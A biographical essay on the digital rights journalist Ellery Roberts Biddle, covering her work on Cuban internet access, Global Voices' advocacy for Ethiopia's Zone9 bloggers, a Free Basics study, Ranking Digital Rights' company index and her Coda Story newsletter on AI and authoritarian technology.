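# Ellery Roberts Biddle: a career in digital rights advocacy and technology journalism

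## From Cuba's internet to Global Voices, up to 2019

Ellery Roberts Biddle is an American editor and writer who has covered technology and human rights since about 2010. She now works at Meedan, a technology nonprofit, and co-wrote *Auditing AI*, which MIT Press published in April 2026, with ten other people. Her first subject was how people in Cuba get online.

Digital rights are human rights, chiefly free expression and privacy, as they apply to the internet and other digital technology. Around 2010, one of the field's main concerns was filtering, in which a government makes internet providers block certain websites. In posts collected on the OpenNet Initiative's *Latin America* page, researchers who had monitored filtering since 2002 counted more than 40 countries that filtered the internet and more than half a billion affected users. Democracies raised other concerns. At about the same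 time, EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, thought the challenges had grown over the previous eight years. European Union law now required member states to ensure that communications data was retained, and online copyright enforcement had become stricter.

Latin America had a small place in this debate. Biddle remarked in Global Voices' *Latin America online freedom of expression* (2011) that the region is often left out because technical filtering is rare there. Sasaki (2010), in *Internet Censorship and Freedom of Expression in Latin America*, had found very few governments there that blocked websites. The two possible exceptions were Cuba and Venezuela, and Sasaki considered the studies of both out of date.

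### Studying Cuba

Biddle earned a degree in English and Spanish from Kenyon College in 2005, according to the Carnegie Council's *Ellery R. Biddle*. She then earned master's degrees in Latin American studies and public policy from the University of Chicago, finishing both by October 2012. Her research there dealt with technology policy and the politics of online expression in Cuba. For it, she interviewed Cuban bloggers, journalists and intellectuals in Cuba and the United States.

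An early result was *Digital Rations* (2011), an article in a Carnegie Council online magazine. Biddle found no evidence that the Cuban government blocked more than a handful of sites, although advocacy groups listed Cuba as an "Internet enemy" beside China and Iran. Most Cubans never reached the global internet because the state gave out access by profession. Doctors, academics, researchers and senior officials could use it at work. Everyone else had Red Cubana, a domestic network that reached only sites hosted in Cuba. "They dole out Internet access the same way they dole out rice," a reporter in Havana told her. An hour in a hotel internet café could cost more than ten dollars, nearly two weeks' pay on a state salary.

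Rationing also worked as political control. People kept their professional standing, and with it their connection, only while they behaved as the government expected, so many censored themselves even when they had an open connection. A new undersea cable to Venezuela would multiply the island's capacity 3,000 times, but Biddle expected it only to improve connections for people who already had them.

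The standard measurements of the time could not detect this. While a student, Biddle also worked as a Latin America researcher for the OpenNet Initiative, a project involving Harvard's Berkman Center that tested whether websites would load from inside a country. One of her posts on the project's blog dates from 10 June 2010. According to its *Country Profiles*, the project sorted sites into four themes (political, social, conflict and security, and internet tools such as email or translation) and gave each theme one of five grades, from "no evidence of filtering" to "pervasive". Two further scores covered how openly a country filtered and how much blocking varied between providers. The *Cuba* profile leaves all of these boxes empty because the project ran no tests there. It draws on secondary sources and concludes that the most significant control was restriction of access to the internet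 as a whole, as Biddle also found in her interviews.

Her next known post was as a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group. She was working there when Chicago Policy Review interviewed her for *The Politics of Internet Access and Expression in Cuba* (2012). A later biography, Silicon Flatirons' *Ellery Roberts Biddle*, says she began working in the field at this job, though the OpenNet post of 2010 suggests she started earlier. In the interview she rejected the idea that an "open" internet means an unregulated one. Supporters of net neutrality, the principle that networks should treat all traffic alike, had lobbied for more regulation. She objected that SOPA, a US anti-piracy bill, would also harm lawful speech. In July 2013 she returned to the subject of Cuba with "Rationing the Digital", which Internet Monitor (2013), a Harvard project, published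 as its first special report.

### Global Voices and Advox

By then she had joined the staff of Global Voices, an international network that publishes writing by bloggers and activists, mostly from outside North America and Europe. Volunteers work with editors to write many of the stories and translate them into other languages. Other outlets can republish the stories under a Creative Commons licence. Advox, also called Global Voices Advocacy, is the part of the network that reports on and campaigns against online censorship and surveillance. Its reporting and campaigning overlap a good deal, since some of its authors live under the governments they write about and risk arrest themselves.

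Biddle started at Global Voices as a volunteer author in 2010, writing about Cuba, and became advocacy editor in 2013. In 2015, Global Voices announced her promotion to advocacy director and credited her with more rigorous coverage from a wider range of regions. The praise came from her employer, but it matches an aim she had set herself. She recalls on her Global Voices community page that she and a colleague resolved in 2013 to diversify Advox's coverage, and she later mapped its stories from 2012 to 2015 to see how they had done. For 2018, she planned a set of templates to make it easier for authors to report an arrest or an act of censorship. She was director until 2019 and then editor-at-large, according to her Global Voices author page. She edited more than 2,000 stories there, according to the biography in New America's *Ellery Roberts Biddle*.

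As editor-at-large, she worked mainly on the Netizen Report, Advox's weekly roundup of digital rights news. The report began in 2011 and reached its 300th edition in July 2018. By then, writers, researchers and activists from 41 countries had contributed, according to Global Voices' *What's happened to digital rights over the past seven years?* (2018). It repeatedly covered arrests of bloggers, the use of terrorism as a reason to restrict speech, and network shutdowns, in which a government deliberately cuts or slows internet or phone service.

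An issue from August 2017, which MediaShift (2017) republished, shows how the bulletin covered both companies and governments. It opened with a long item on Free Basics, a Facebook app that Advox contributors had just tested in six countries. Global Voices reported that the version from one Ghanaian carrier, Tigo, came only in English. A shorter item followed on South Sudan, where the authorities had apparently imposed a partial block on four websites on 24 July.

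### The Zone9 campaign

Advox's campaign for Ethiopia's Zone9 bloggers began as an effort to free its own colleagues. Zone9 was a collective blog that promoted human rights and government accountability in a country where the state controlled most media. In 2012 its members began working with Global Voices to build an edition in Amharic, Ethiopia's most widely spoken language.

On 25 and 26 April 2014 the authorities arrested six of the bloggers and three journalists, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ethiopia's Zone 9 Bloggers Acquitted* (2015). Four of the nine had led the Amharic translation work. The authorities first accused the nine of inciting public disorder through social media and taking support from a foreign government. In July prosecutors charged them under Ethiopia's Anti-Terrorism Proclamation of 2009, along with a tenth member, Soliyana Shimeles, who was charged in her absence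 because she lived in the United States.

The timeline in Global Voices' *Behind Bars in Ethiopia* shows that the network reported the arrests on 26 April, led the Netizen Report with Ethiopia on 30 April, and called for the prisoners' release on 2 May. A day later it reported an appeal by advocates to the African Commission and United Nations experts. Biddle, then advocacy editor, wrote many of the campaign's posts, according to her 2014 Global Voices author page. She invited readers to an Africa-wide "tweetathon" on 14 May, in which supporters would post under one hashtag, and to a worldwide one in several languages on 31 July. Her report on the worldwide event listed supporters from Hong Kong, Islamabad, Cairo and San Francisco. The bloggers had by then spent 102 days in prison.

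Advox also published what the prisoners wrote. Friends smuggled out an account of detention by Befeqadu Hailu, a founding member of Zone9, and a letter from another founder, Natnael Feleke, to US Secretary of State John Kerry. Natnael had spoken with Kerry at a public event in Addis Ababa in 2013, and prosecutors made that meeting part of their case. In his letter, he asked the US government to reconsider its support for the Ethiopian government. In the spring and summer of 2015, as the court repeatedly adjourned, Advox ran profiles of individual prisoners.

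On 8 and 9 July 2015, shortly before President Barack Obama visited Ethiopia, the authorities dropped the charges against five of the nine and freed them without explanation. Human rights advocates guessed that the government wanted to deflect criticism before the visit. If so, publicity abroad probably helped, but many organisations contributed to it and nobody can say how much difference Advox made. A court acquitted the remaining four of terrorism on 16 October, after 539 days in prison and 39 hearings. Global Voices (2015) welcomed the verdict and pledged to keep fighting for free expression in Ethiopia.

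The case continued for more than two years after that. Befeqadu left prison on bail, still facing a separate charge of incitement to violence. In April 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that Natnael and Atnaf Berhane should face the same charge, which carried up to ten years in prison, according to CPJ's *Ethiopia Supreme Court says two Zone 9 bloggers should face incitement charges* (2017). Prosecutors dropped the charges against all three in February 2018, according to the National Academies' *Longstanding Case Against Ethiopian Scientific Colleagues Is Dropped* (2018). On 25 March security forces arrested Befeqadu again, along with Mahlet Fantahun, one of the five freed in 2015. PEN America's *Zone 9 Bloggers* now lists the group as released.

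### Against the "Cuban Spring"

While running Advox, Biddle was also a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Center for Internet and Society (later the Berkman Klein Center) from 2014 to 2017. In December 2014, Presidents Obama and Raúl Castro announced a thaw in relations, and American reporters began asking how the internet would affect Cuba.

One popular idea was a "Cuban Spring", which *The 'Cuban Spring' Fallacy* (Wylie and Glidden, 2013) defines as the belief that dissidents will use the internet, mobile phones and social media to start a popular uprising like those of the Arab Spring. Biddle challenged this idea in an April 2015 talk with Elaine Díaz, a journalism professor at the University of Havana with whom she had worked since 2010. *Deconstructing the 'Cuban Spring' Fantasy* (Berkman Klein Center, 2015) gives their aim as countering misinformation and sensationalism in online reporting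 on Cuban technology. In a second talk, announced in *The Internetish Things of Cuba* (Berkman Klein Center, 2016), she described how people use the internet "in fits and starts" and criticised Western ideas about technology and freedom as applied to Cuba.

Her case against the idea is spread across what she published between 2011 and 2017. Few Cubans could reach the global internet, and many of those who could had their connection through a state job and had reason to be careful how they used it. The outspoken bloggers whom foreigners admired were exceptions. Information circulated largely by email and on flash drives passed between friends, an "offline" internet that did not fit the picture of a revolt organised on Twitter. She said in 2012 that many Cubans hoped for a "third way", in which the system would change substantially without being overthrown.

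In Global Voices' *If you really want to know what's happening with tech in Cuba* (2017), she also criticised editors at reputable organisations who wanted a story about the US "saving" Cuba with technology even when her article did not support one. For example, an Associated Press report ran in English under a headline about an "explosion in internet access as ties with US grow", while the Spanish version had the same text under a headline only about Cubans' unique ways of getting online. News outlets had also presented a Havana art studio as a state-of-the-art Google technology centre. Biddle visited, talked to employees, and concluded that Google had supplied 20 laptops, 20 cardboard headsets and a lot of promotional material. The artist who owned the studio provided its public WiFi, with the government's approval.

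The part of this argument about access is stronger than the part about the press, because it rests on prices and state policy that anyone could check. Her evidence about the press was a handful of headlines and her own dealings with editors, which is enough to show that major outlets ran misleading stories, but not how common those stories were.

### Free Basics in Real Life

A few months later, Advox studied Free Basics, an app with which Facebook made the same promise on a much larger scale. The app gave mobile users a small set of online services without data charges. By 2017 it was active in 63 countries, and Facebook presented it as an "on ramp" that would bring poor people to the internet. The New America biography credits Biddle with leading the study. Seven contributors did the research, with the Ghanaian blogger Kofi Yeboah as coordinator.

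They worked in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. In spring 2017 each researcher used the app in their home country and judged it against benchmarks the group had drawn up with outside experts. The benchmarks covered usability, quality of connection, language, content and privacy (Global Voices, *Can Facebook Connect the Next Billion?*, 2017). The full report, Global Voices' *Free Basics in Real Life* (2017), is 35 pages long.

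None of the versions the researchers tried met the language needs of local people. In Pakistan and the Philippines, both heavily multilingual, the app came in a single local language. It had no email service and little independent local news, but many corporate services from the US and Britain. It also put some services on the opening screen and made the rest harder to find, a two-tier system the researchers considered a breach of net neutrality. Nieman Lab's *What hath Facebook wrought?* (2017) reported that in Mexico the only local site in the top tier belonged to the foundation of Carlos Slim, who controlled the phone company offering the app. In Kenya, it reported, a jobs site on the main menu asked for payment as soon as a user tapped on it.

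The privacy finding was perhaps the most serious. Facebook collected metadata, or records of what users did and when, on all activity in Free Basics, even when users had not logged into Facebook. The researchers suspected that the app's limits existed to increase this collection, though they granted that some internet is better than none. Biddle was blunter. TechSpot's *New report slams Facebook's Free Basics program* quoted her as saying that the app made its user "a mostly passive consumer of mostly western corporate content", which she called "digital colonialism".

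Facebook replied that the study contained "significant inaccuracies", but named none in the statement that Nieman Lab printed. It added that a small group in a handful of countries could not reflect the experience of millions of users in more than 65. This objection is partly fair, because the researchers did not survey users and so could not say how many people found the app helpful. But one careful tester can establish that a menu lacks a language or that a "free" site asks for money.

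Computer scientists were studying Free Basics at the same time, so the claim in New America's biography that the project was "the only study of its kind" is hard to accept. In October 2017, Sen, Ahmad and colleagues published *Inside the Walled Garden*, a study of Free Basics in Pakistan and South Africa that they described as the first independent analysis. They set up services on the platform, measured traffic from both ends, and found network performance 4 to 12 times worse than for paid equivalents. A month later, Singh, Nanda and colleagues published a broader audit, *Leveraging Facebook's Free Basics Engine for Web Service Deployment in Developing Regions*, for which paid participants in 15 countries ran an app that collected the full lists of services. The 15 included all of Biddle's six countries except Ghana.

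Singh and colleagues also judged Facebook more favorably. They found that 80% of services appeared in only one or two countries, and took this as a sign that local developers were using the platform. Facebook approved the researchers' own services within two weeks, asking only for technical changes, and listed services alphabetically. Much of the disagreement arises because Singh and colleagues counted everything on the list, while the Global Voices testers gave weight to what a user sees first. Singh and colleagues did note that the landing page showed two or three services per topic and left the others in a long list below, which is close to the two tiers that Global Voices objected to. The biography's claim holds, at most, for the Global Voices study's distinctive method, in which residents of six countries used the app as a customer would and judged it by the standards of digital rights.

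In her last articles as director, Biddle often wrote about the cost of getting online. In 2018 she covered a Ugandan tax on social media that, according to her Global Voices author page, raised connection costs for the poorest residents by 10%. She also wrote about Google's plans for China that year. After stepping down as director in 2019, she continued with the Netizen Report and then moved to Ranking Digital Rights, where her main work became evaluating technology companies.

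## Ranking Digital Rights: judging technology companies, from 2020

Ranking Digital Rights is a research group that scores large technology and telecommunications companies on their published policies, using standards taken from international human rights law. Rebecca MacKinnon, who had also launched the Netizen Report, founded it in 2013. The group published its first Corporate Accountability Index in November 2015, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights*. In 2020 it was an affiliate of New America's Open Technology Institute. It joined the World Benchmarking Alliance in 2024 and now describes itself as independent.

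Biddle first worked with the group on a March 2020 report about the business models of social media companies. She joined the staff that September, while the group was preparing its fifth index.

### How the index scores a company

The 2020 index, published in February 2021, covered 14 digital platforms and 12 telecommunications companies. Ranking Digital Rights' *2020 RDR Index methodology* sets out 58 indicators in three categories: governance, freedom of expression and information, and privacy. Researchers read company policies in force between February 2019 and September 2020 but did not test the products. Companies could dispute their preliminary results, but the group changed a score only if a company cited a public document that supported the change.

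Each indicator consists of several questions, called elements. For example, Ranking Digital Rights' *F12. Algorithmic content curation, recommendation, and/or ranking systems* deals with the software that decides what users see in a feed or a list of recommendations. A company must clearly disclose:

1. whether it uses algorithms to curate, recommend or rank content;
2. how it uses them, including the variables that influence the results;
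3. what control users have over those variables;
4. whether automated ranking is on by default;
5. that users can opt in to it.

Ranking Digital Rights gives companies 100 points for full disclosure, 50 for partial disclosure and 0 for none, according to its *2020 Research Process*. It leaves questions that do not apply to a company out of the average. For example, a hypothetical platform would score 40% (200 points out of 500) if it stated plainly that it ranks posts (100), named some of the variables (50), explained some of the controls (50) and published nothing on the last two questions (0 and 0).

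A platform that ranks posts by default and discloses it gets full marks on the fourth question, whatever the ranking does to its users. Only the fifth question clearly rewards a design choice, so F12 mostly measures how open companies are. Few did well even on that. In *Moving fast and breaking us all*, an essay that accompanied the index, Biddle and Zhang reported that nine of the 14 platforms gave some information about whether they used such systems, but all of them were vague about how they used them.

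Google scored 48% overall and came fourth among the platforms. Its score had dropped by more than 13 percentage points since 2019, the largest fall of any company, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Why Google, Microsoft, and Facebook had the biggest score declines in 2020* (2021). Much of the drop was probably due to the group's new indicators on algorithms and targeted advertising, which lowered companies' scores by five points on average. But Google and AT&T were the only companies that did not improve on their 2019 scores on comparable indicators, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive summary*.

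Twitter came first among the platforms with 53%, and Amazon came last with 20%, five points behind its Chinese rival Alibaba. Oribhabor and Micek (2021) pointed out in *Putting a check on Big Tech* that only two of the 26 companies scored above 50%.

A higher score on the index means that a company has told the public more about its policies, but its service may not be safer. Alibaba had published more than Amazon about how it collects and keeps data, probably because Chinese regulations on personal data were tightening. The group gives credit for a disclosure whatever the reason for it. Yet its researchers thought Amazon appeared to do more than Alibaba to protect users from government abuses, at least in its home market.

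### "It's the business model"

Before joining the staff, Biddle co-wrote the report "It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model: Democracy's Online Speech Challenge", published on 17 March 2020. Ranking Digital Rights' *Policymakers must focus on surveillance-based business models* (2020) names Nathalie Maréchal, the group's senior policy analyst, as co-author and describes Biddle as a journalist and digital rights advocate.

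American politicians of both parties were then looking for ways to hold internet companies responsible for disinformation and hate speech. Many wanted to amend or revoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Maréchal and Biddle thought these politicians were wrong to focus on Section 230.

Their argument starts with how companies such as Facebook, Google and Twitter make money. The companies collect data about their users and sell advertisers the chance to reach the people most likely to respond. The algorithms that spread ordinary posts work like those that place advertisements, showing each user whatever they predict that user will engage with. A false or hateful message can therefore reach thousands or millions of people if it goes first to those most likely to share it.

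Companies use other algorithms to find and remove posts that break their rules, but these tools cannot understand context or intent. A law that forced companies to remove more posts more quickly would therefore lead them to remove a great deal of legitimate speech too. Maréchal and Biddle concluded that no available technology could rid the internet of extremism and falsehood without unacceptably damaging free expression. Changing the systems that spread posts, however, could make harmful material much less common while leaving people free to publish. On its page for the series, Ranking Digital Rights describes this as a focus on "reach rather than speech".

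Only the companies knew enough about their systems to say how to change them. Maréchal and Biddle therefore wanted Congress to require disclosure first and decide later whether to regulate the algorithms. According to Axios' *Report urges alternative to tampering with tech's liability shield* (2020), they proposed laws that would require platforms to publish their rules for posts and targeted advertisements, report what they removed for breaking those rules, and explain the algorithms that determine what users see.

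Ranking Digital Rights' *It's Not Just the Content, It's the Business Model* also recommended that companies let users decide whether and how algorithms shape what they see, and allow anyone whose speech is restricted to appeal. A second report in the series called for a national privacy law to limit how companies use personal information. It also proposed requiring companies to assess how all their products affect human rights and to be open about the results.

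The report blames a whole business model, but its demand for transparency is mild by comparison. Axios noted that platforms might find transparency far more palatable than losing their immunity from lawsuits. Maréchal replied that disclosure was "a necessary first step toward accountability" and not the end goal. Facebook and Google responded to the report in April 2020, but Twitter did not, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech companies' surveillance-based business models raise human rights concerns & threaten democracy* (2020).

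### Do the algorithms cause the harm?

The most serious objection is that the report may blame the wrong thing. *In Defense of Algorithms*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argues that a wealth of research contradicts the idea that algorithms are ruining people's minds and American society. If people seek out extreme material anyway, ranking content differently would not help much.

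Biddle and Zhang cite some evidence on the other side. In a 2016 study of users in Germany, Facebook's own researchers found that when people joined an extremist group on the site, 64% of the time it was because Facebook had recommended it. The company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, but the finding does not show how many of these people would have found a similar group on their own.

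More recently, Shen (2025) compared the print and online headlines of major US newspapers and found the online ones more ideologically slanted and more emotional. After Facebook announced a major change to its algorithm, the slant of the online headlines immediately moved closer to that of the print headlines. This is good evidence that a platform's ranking system can influence what newsrooms write, though slanted headlines are a much milder problem than the ones that worried Maréchal and Biddle. Shen also found that readers value content that matches their views, so the algorithm was building on an existing preference.

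The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes a middle position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. He argues that many of these effects emerge from users and algorithms acting on each other, and that researchers are far from explaining how, partly because platforms do not give them enough access. This seems right, and it makes the report's diagnosis look too confident. But it also supports the report's main proposal, because nobody can settle the question without information the companies hold.

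The First Amendment may also make it hard for Congress to order Facebook to rank posts differently. The Future of Free Speech's *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick* (2025) treats algorithmic curation as a form of editorial discretion, which the amendment protects. The privacy law in the second report would partly avoid this problem, because it would restrict the data used in ranking but leave the ranking itself to the company. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amplification and Its Discontents*, an essay on regulating the spread of harmful content, also suggests that privacy-based laws may be valuable here.

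### Editorial director and projects director

Ranking Digital Rights announced Biddle as its first editorial director in September 2020. The group had concentrated on its annual ranking and now wanted to publish articles, charts and social media posts throughout the year. According to its *Welcome Ellery and Aliya*, Biddle's job was to develop material that connected the group's data with the policies behind it and their practical effects on users. Aliya Bhatia, who joined at the same time as communications officer, was to get this material to the people who could use it.

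The group had begun drafting its indicators on algorithms and advertising in January 2019, well before Biddle arrived. Her main contribution to the index was probably explaining the results, and the essay she wrote with Zhang, a research analyst, is the best example. Her subject had also changed since the Zone9 case, when Advox campaigned for the release of people a government had jailed for their writing. The essay describes censorship that no official had ordered.

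In October 2020, Nigerians were protesting against the Special Anti-Robbery Squad (SARS), a violent police unit. The army attacked demonstrators, and people posted photos and videos of the violence under the hashtag #EndSARS. Instagram began labelling some of these posts as false and showing them to fewer people. A Facebook employee later explained the mistake to Tomiwa Ilori, a scholar at the University of Pretoria. Fact-checkers had debunked a doctored image about the SARS virus, and the company's software had then matched other images to it, including some from the protests.

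In Biddle's earlier Free Basics study, testers could see most of the product's faults on their own phones. But a user whose post reached fewer people than usual might never learn why, so the essay looks at how companies build their systems and whether they check them for harm. Only Alibaba, Apple and Baidu told users that their information helped to develop or train algorithms. Six of the platforms belonged to the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body, and four had published AI principles or an ethics commitment. None had published a policy to respect human rights in its use of algorithms. Biddle and Zhang called ethics commitments "a toothless tiger" because nobody can enforce them, whereas human rights law offers a framework that most states have already accepted.

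The essay goes too far when it takes the lack of public explanation as a sign that companies do not oversee their own systems. Biddle and Zhang grant that companies may follow strong rules internally, and a company can check its algorithms carefully without publishing the results. The Instagram error is better evidence of poor control, because the company's own staff explained it.

Tech Policy Press, an online publication on technology and democracy, identified Biddle as projects director when it published her article *Follow the money* on 6 April 2021. According to her Ranking Digital Rights biography, she led the group's projects and policy teams in this post. The article followed a congressional hearing on disinformation at which the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter testified. Biddle (2021) called the companies' fact-checking labels and abuse-detecting algorithms "a sideshow" and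 praised lawmakers for asking about profits.

Facebook had published a new human rights policy nine days before the hearing. Biddle noticed that it never mentioned advertising, which brought in nearly 99% of the company's revenue. Facebook had made a limited effort to check whether its ads led to unlawful discrimination in the United States, but only after lawsuits. She found no public evidence that Google had assessed the effects of its ad targeting at all. She was also sceptical of Apple, which had begun to require apps to ask permission before collecting users' data. The requirement would protect privacy, but it would also make data harder for rivals to gather and put Apple in a better position to profit from its own data.

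### The RADAR

Biddle also wrote for the RADAR, the group's email newsletter. The earliest issue on her Ranking Digital Rights author page, from October 2020, is about Apple. Later issues covered China's technology companies, what investors should ask about digital rights, and a wave of censorship on Facebook and Instagram in May 2021. Like the Netizen Report, the RADAR combined a main story with short news items, but it usually started with something a company had done.

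Ranking Digital Rights' issue of 17 June 2021, *Governments are testing Twitter. And we're testing TikTok*, covers both her old and new subjects. It opens with two disputes between Twitter and governments. In India, new rules required large platforms to set up local complaint procedures, among other things. Facebook and Google took steps to comply, but Twitter at first did not. After Twitter labelled a tweet by a ruling party official as "manipulated media", security authorities came to its offices to investigate. The company then promised to try to comply with the law.

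Twitter removed a tweet in which Nigerian President Muhammadu Buhari made a veiled threat against the Igbo, one of the country's largest ethnic groups. The next day the government blocked Twitter nationwide, and officials threatened to arrest anyone who got around the block with a VPN, a tool that disguises where a user is connecting from.

Advox would have covered the Nigerian block as an act of state censorship, and the newsletter supported local activists who condemned it. But the newsletter also discussed how far companies follow local laws and whether they enforce their own rules in every country where they operate, which was hard to tell without better reporting from the companies. A government can more easily present the removal of a president's tweet as foreign meddling if the company has never shown that it treats other politicians the same way.

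According to the same issue, the group joined Access Now and the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre in mid-May in asking each of the 26 companies to make a single improvement. A month later, only Kakao, Vodafone and Verizon Media had replied. The issue also quotes Biddle's comments to Politico on Google's agreement to build a cloud region, or cluster of data centres, in Israel. She said her group was pushing Google to be "as transparent as possible about what they're agreeing to do", including how it would protect people's privacy.

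The TikTok evaluation promised in that issue came out in July. In September the newsletter covered the Facebook Files, a Wall Street Journal series based on leaked company documents. Ranking Digital Rights (2021) saw the documents as proof that Facebook put user engagement ahead of the public interest even when lives were at risk. Maréchal and Biddle had made a similar argument without access to such documents. The last issue on Biddle's author page, about encryption, was published on 21 October 2021. New America later described her as the former projects director of Ranking Digital Rights, but the date she left is not public.

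## Coda Story: editing and writing on authoritarian technology, to 2024

Biddle's next known job was at Coda Story, a nonprofit news organisation that reports on the causes of international crises. She was writing for it by November 2022, about a year after her last newsletter for Ranking Digital Rights. One of her newsletters in Coda's archive covers Turkey's block on social media after a bombing in Istanbul that month. Her latest known article for Coda dates from 29 February 2024, according to her alumni page at the Berkman Klein Center. A later biography on an events site, agor.app's *Eventi di Ellery Roberts Biddle*, gives her title as senior editor. She edited other people's reporting and wrote a weekly newsletter, where she set out her views on AI.

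### The idea of "authoritarian tech"

Natalia Antelava, a journalist from Georgia, co-founded Coda after working as a BBC foreign correspondent. CIMA, a media centre at the National Endowment for Democracy, dates the founding to 2016, while Antelava gives 2017 in JSK Journalism Fellowships' *Rising above the noise*. She had left the BBC because it wanted ever more small updates for its 24-hour channel and social media, where her stories lost their context. Coda's reporters would instead follow a few themes over long periods. Foundations and private donors fund this work. Coda Story's *About Coda* lists the MacArthur Foundation, Open Society Foundations and the National Endowment for Democracy among them.

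One of Coda Story's themes was "authoritarian tech". In a newsletter published before Biddle joined, a Coda Story writer explained that the staff had chosen the name because something interesting was happening where politics and technology meet, but was not sure that it amounted to a single phenomenon. The main example came from the Vietnam War, when the US military collected data on small villages to measure its progress. The writer thought that turning people's lives into stored data was central to authoritarian technology, because the governments and companies that design such systems build their own political views into them.

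"Authoritarian technology" refers to a way of using power that democracies can be guilty of too. Coda Story has given facial recognition, deepfakes and predictive algorithms as examples. This broad definition suited Biddle, who had already written about Cuba's government and Facebook.

### Stories she assigned and edited

The agor.app biography credits Biddle with commissioning and editing stories honoured by the Orwell Foundation, the European Journalism Centre, the Fetisov Journalism Awards and the Society of Professional Journalists, but it does not name the stories. Coda Story's *Our Awards* credits reporters and not editors, so matching her to a particular story involves some guesswork.

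The most likely match is Anna-Catherine Brigida's investigation of surveillance technology in Honduras. Brigida won first prize for contribution to civil rights at the 2023 Fetisov Journalism Awards. She had reported on the same subject as Coda's Bruno Fellow in 2022. Biddle later praised the article for showing how police surveillance strengthened a state that wanted to protect its power and its place in the drug trade.

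Two other matches involve the reporter Isobel Cockerell. She was shortlisted for the 2023 Orwell Prize for several pieces, including "Escaping China's Surveillance Net", according to The Orwell Foundation's *Isobel Cockerell*. That piece is close to Biddle's subject, but Cockerell had covered surveillance for Coda since 2018 and may have worked on it with someone other than Biddle. Cockerell also won a Climate Journalism Award for an article about the Swedish Arctic, which is probably the recognition from the European Journalism Centre. Coda lists no prize from the Society of Professional Journalists.

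Biddle's account of Coda's technology coverage in 2023 includes stories on migration and content moderation. Zach Campbell and Lorenzo D'Agostino investigated a Vienna agency that had received hundreds of millions of euros in EU contracts to supply surveillance equipment and other help to countries that stop migrants from reaching Europe. They told the story through Fabrice Ngo, a Cameroonian mechanic who nearly died after the Tunisian coast guard seized his boat's motor. Erica Hellerstein reported from Nairobi on content moderators for Meta, Facebook's parent company. The moderators reviewed hundreds of posts a day, including beheadings and sexual abuse, for low wages, and nearly 200 of them sued Meta.

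Hellerstein also wrote about a Honduran woman who could not seek asylum in the United States because CBP One, a government smartphone app, did not work properly. Biddle hoped that a lawsuit by an immigrants' rights coalition would test whether the government could make asylum depend on an app. President Trump ended the app's asylum appointments on 20 January 2025 but did not restore an easier route to asylum.

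In July 2023 Biddle introduced Caitlin Thompson's investigation of a tool that New Mexico's child welfare agency had used since 2020. The tool helped caseworkers decide whether to remove a child from home after an allegation of abuse or neglect. The agency was short of staff and wanted better outcomes for children. Thompson spent months talking to current and former employees, and found that in some cases the tool had been the deciding factor, with grave effects for the children.

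### The weekly newsletter

The stated aim of Biddle's newsletter, Authoritarian Tech, was to track "how people in power are abusing technology". By the second half of 2023, a typical edition opened with an essay on one subject, followed by short items of world news and a reading list. The format resembled that of the Netizen Report, her earlier weekly digest, but the essays were more personal. She interviewed researchers, made jokes, and said when she did not know something.

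Coda Story's archive lists 15 of her editions from October 2023 to February 2024. Four opened with AI. At least seven dealt with Gaza, the West Bank or Israel, on subjects such as internet blackouts and Meta's removal of Palestinian posts. Others covered network shutdowns in Pakistan, Senegal and Sudan, the effect of a new British law on Wikipedia, and technology companies' influence over universities. She now wrote regularly about AI, but she still wrote more about censorship, surveillance and social media.

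### Present harms and the risk of extinction

Biddle's most direct argument about priorities in AI was *The AI apocalypse might begin with a cost-cutting healthcare algorithm* (July 2023). Patients in California had just sued Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, for wrongly denying their claims with the help of an algorithm called PXDX. Biddle reported that Cigna had used it to deny 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending about 1.2 seconds on each. When customers appealed, they won roughly 80% of the time.

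Biddle attributed the 1.2 seconds to the software, but ProPublica, the news organisation that first exposed the system, attributed it to Cigna's doctors, who signed off denials in batches after the software had flagged them. The 80% figure covers only customers who appealed, and they may have had stronger cases than the rest.

Cigna told ProPublica that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. Biddle answered that medical bills can bankrupt Americans and make them afraid to see a doctor. This is a good answer, though she supported it with a physician's experience of untreated patients rather than data on Cigna's customers.

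She contrasted the case with a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had published that May. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. Biddle thought the signatories were drawing attention away from harm that algorithms were already doing. She also accused them of offering to protect the public from a technology they were profiting from. Altman had toured the world to meet heads of state, and Biddle wrote that a week after he visited the EU, its planned AI Act "had been watered down to suit his company's best interests".

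She considered it an illusion that technology would start acting on its own. In her view, any system results from many choices by real people, and this would remain true "for the foreseeable future".

Hinton disagrees, arguing that AI may become more intelligent than people and that there are very few examples of less intelligent beings controlling more intelligent ones. When the statement came out, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said that societies can manage several risks at once and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms.

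The two sides conflict less than Biddle suggests. An insurer can deny valid claims today, and a more capable system can still threaten everyone later. The two concerns do compete for lawmakers' attention because they need different remedies, such as a right to appeal an insurer's decision and testing of dangerous models. But Biddle gave no evidence that talk of extinction had made regulators neglect insurance. There is some reason to share her suspicion of Altman's motives, since his company had lobbied over the AI Act, but little reason to suspect Hinton's, since he left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers.

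The disagreement about whether technology can act alone is deeper. Biddle's position has become much harder to defend now that companies run AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. People decide to build and use these agents, but that does not guarantee that they can control them.

Her concern about insurers has held up much better. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithms Decide Who Gets Health Care* (2026) describes how private insurers use AI in Medicare Advantage, a public programme mainly for older Americans. Their algorithms reportedly predict how long a patient should need therapy or rehabilitation, and the insurers stop paying at that point. Very few patients appeal, and those who do may wait months or years for a final decision. According to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*, many insurers have no robust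 way to check their AI tools for errors or bias. Michelle Mello, one of the researchers, said that insurers complain of being vilified but have not published the information that would show their tools help patients.

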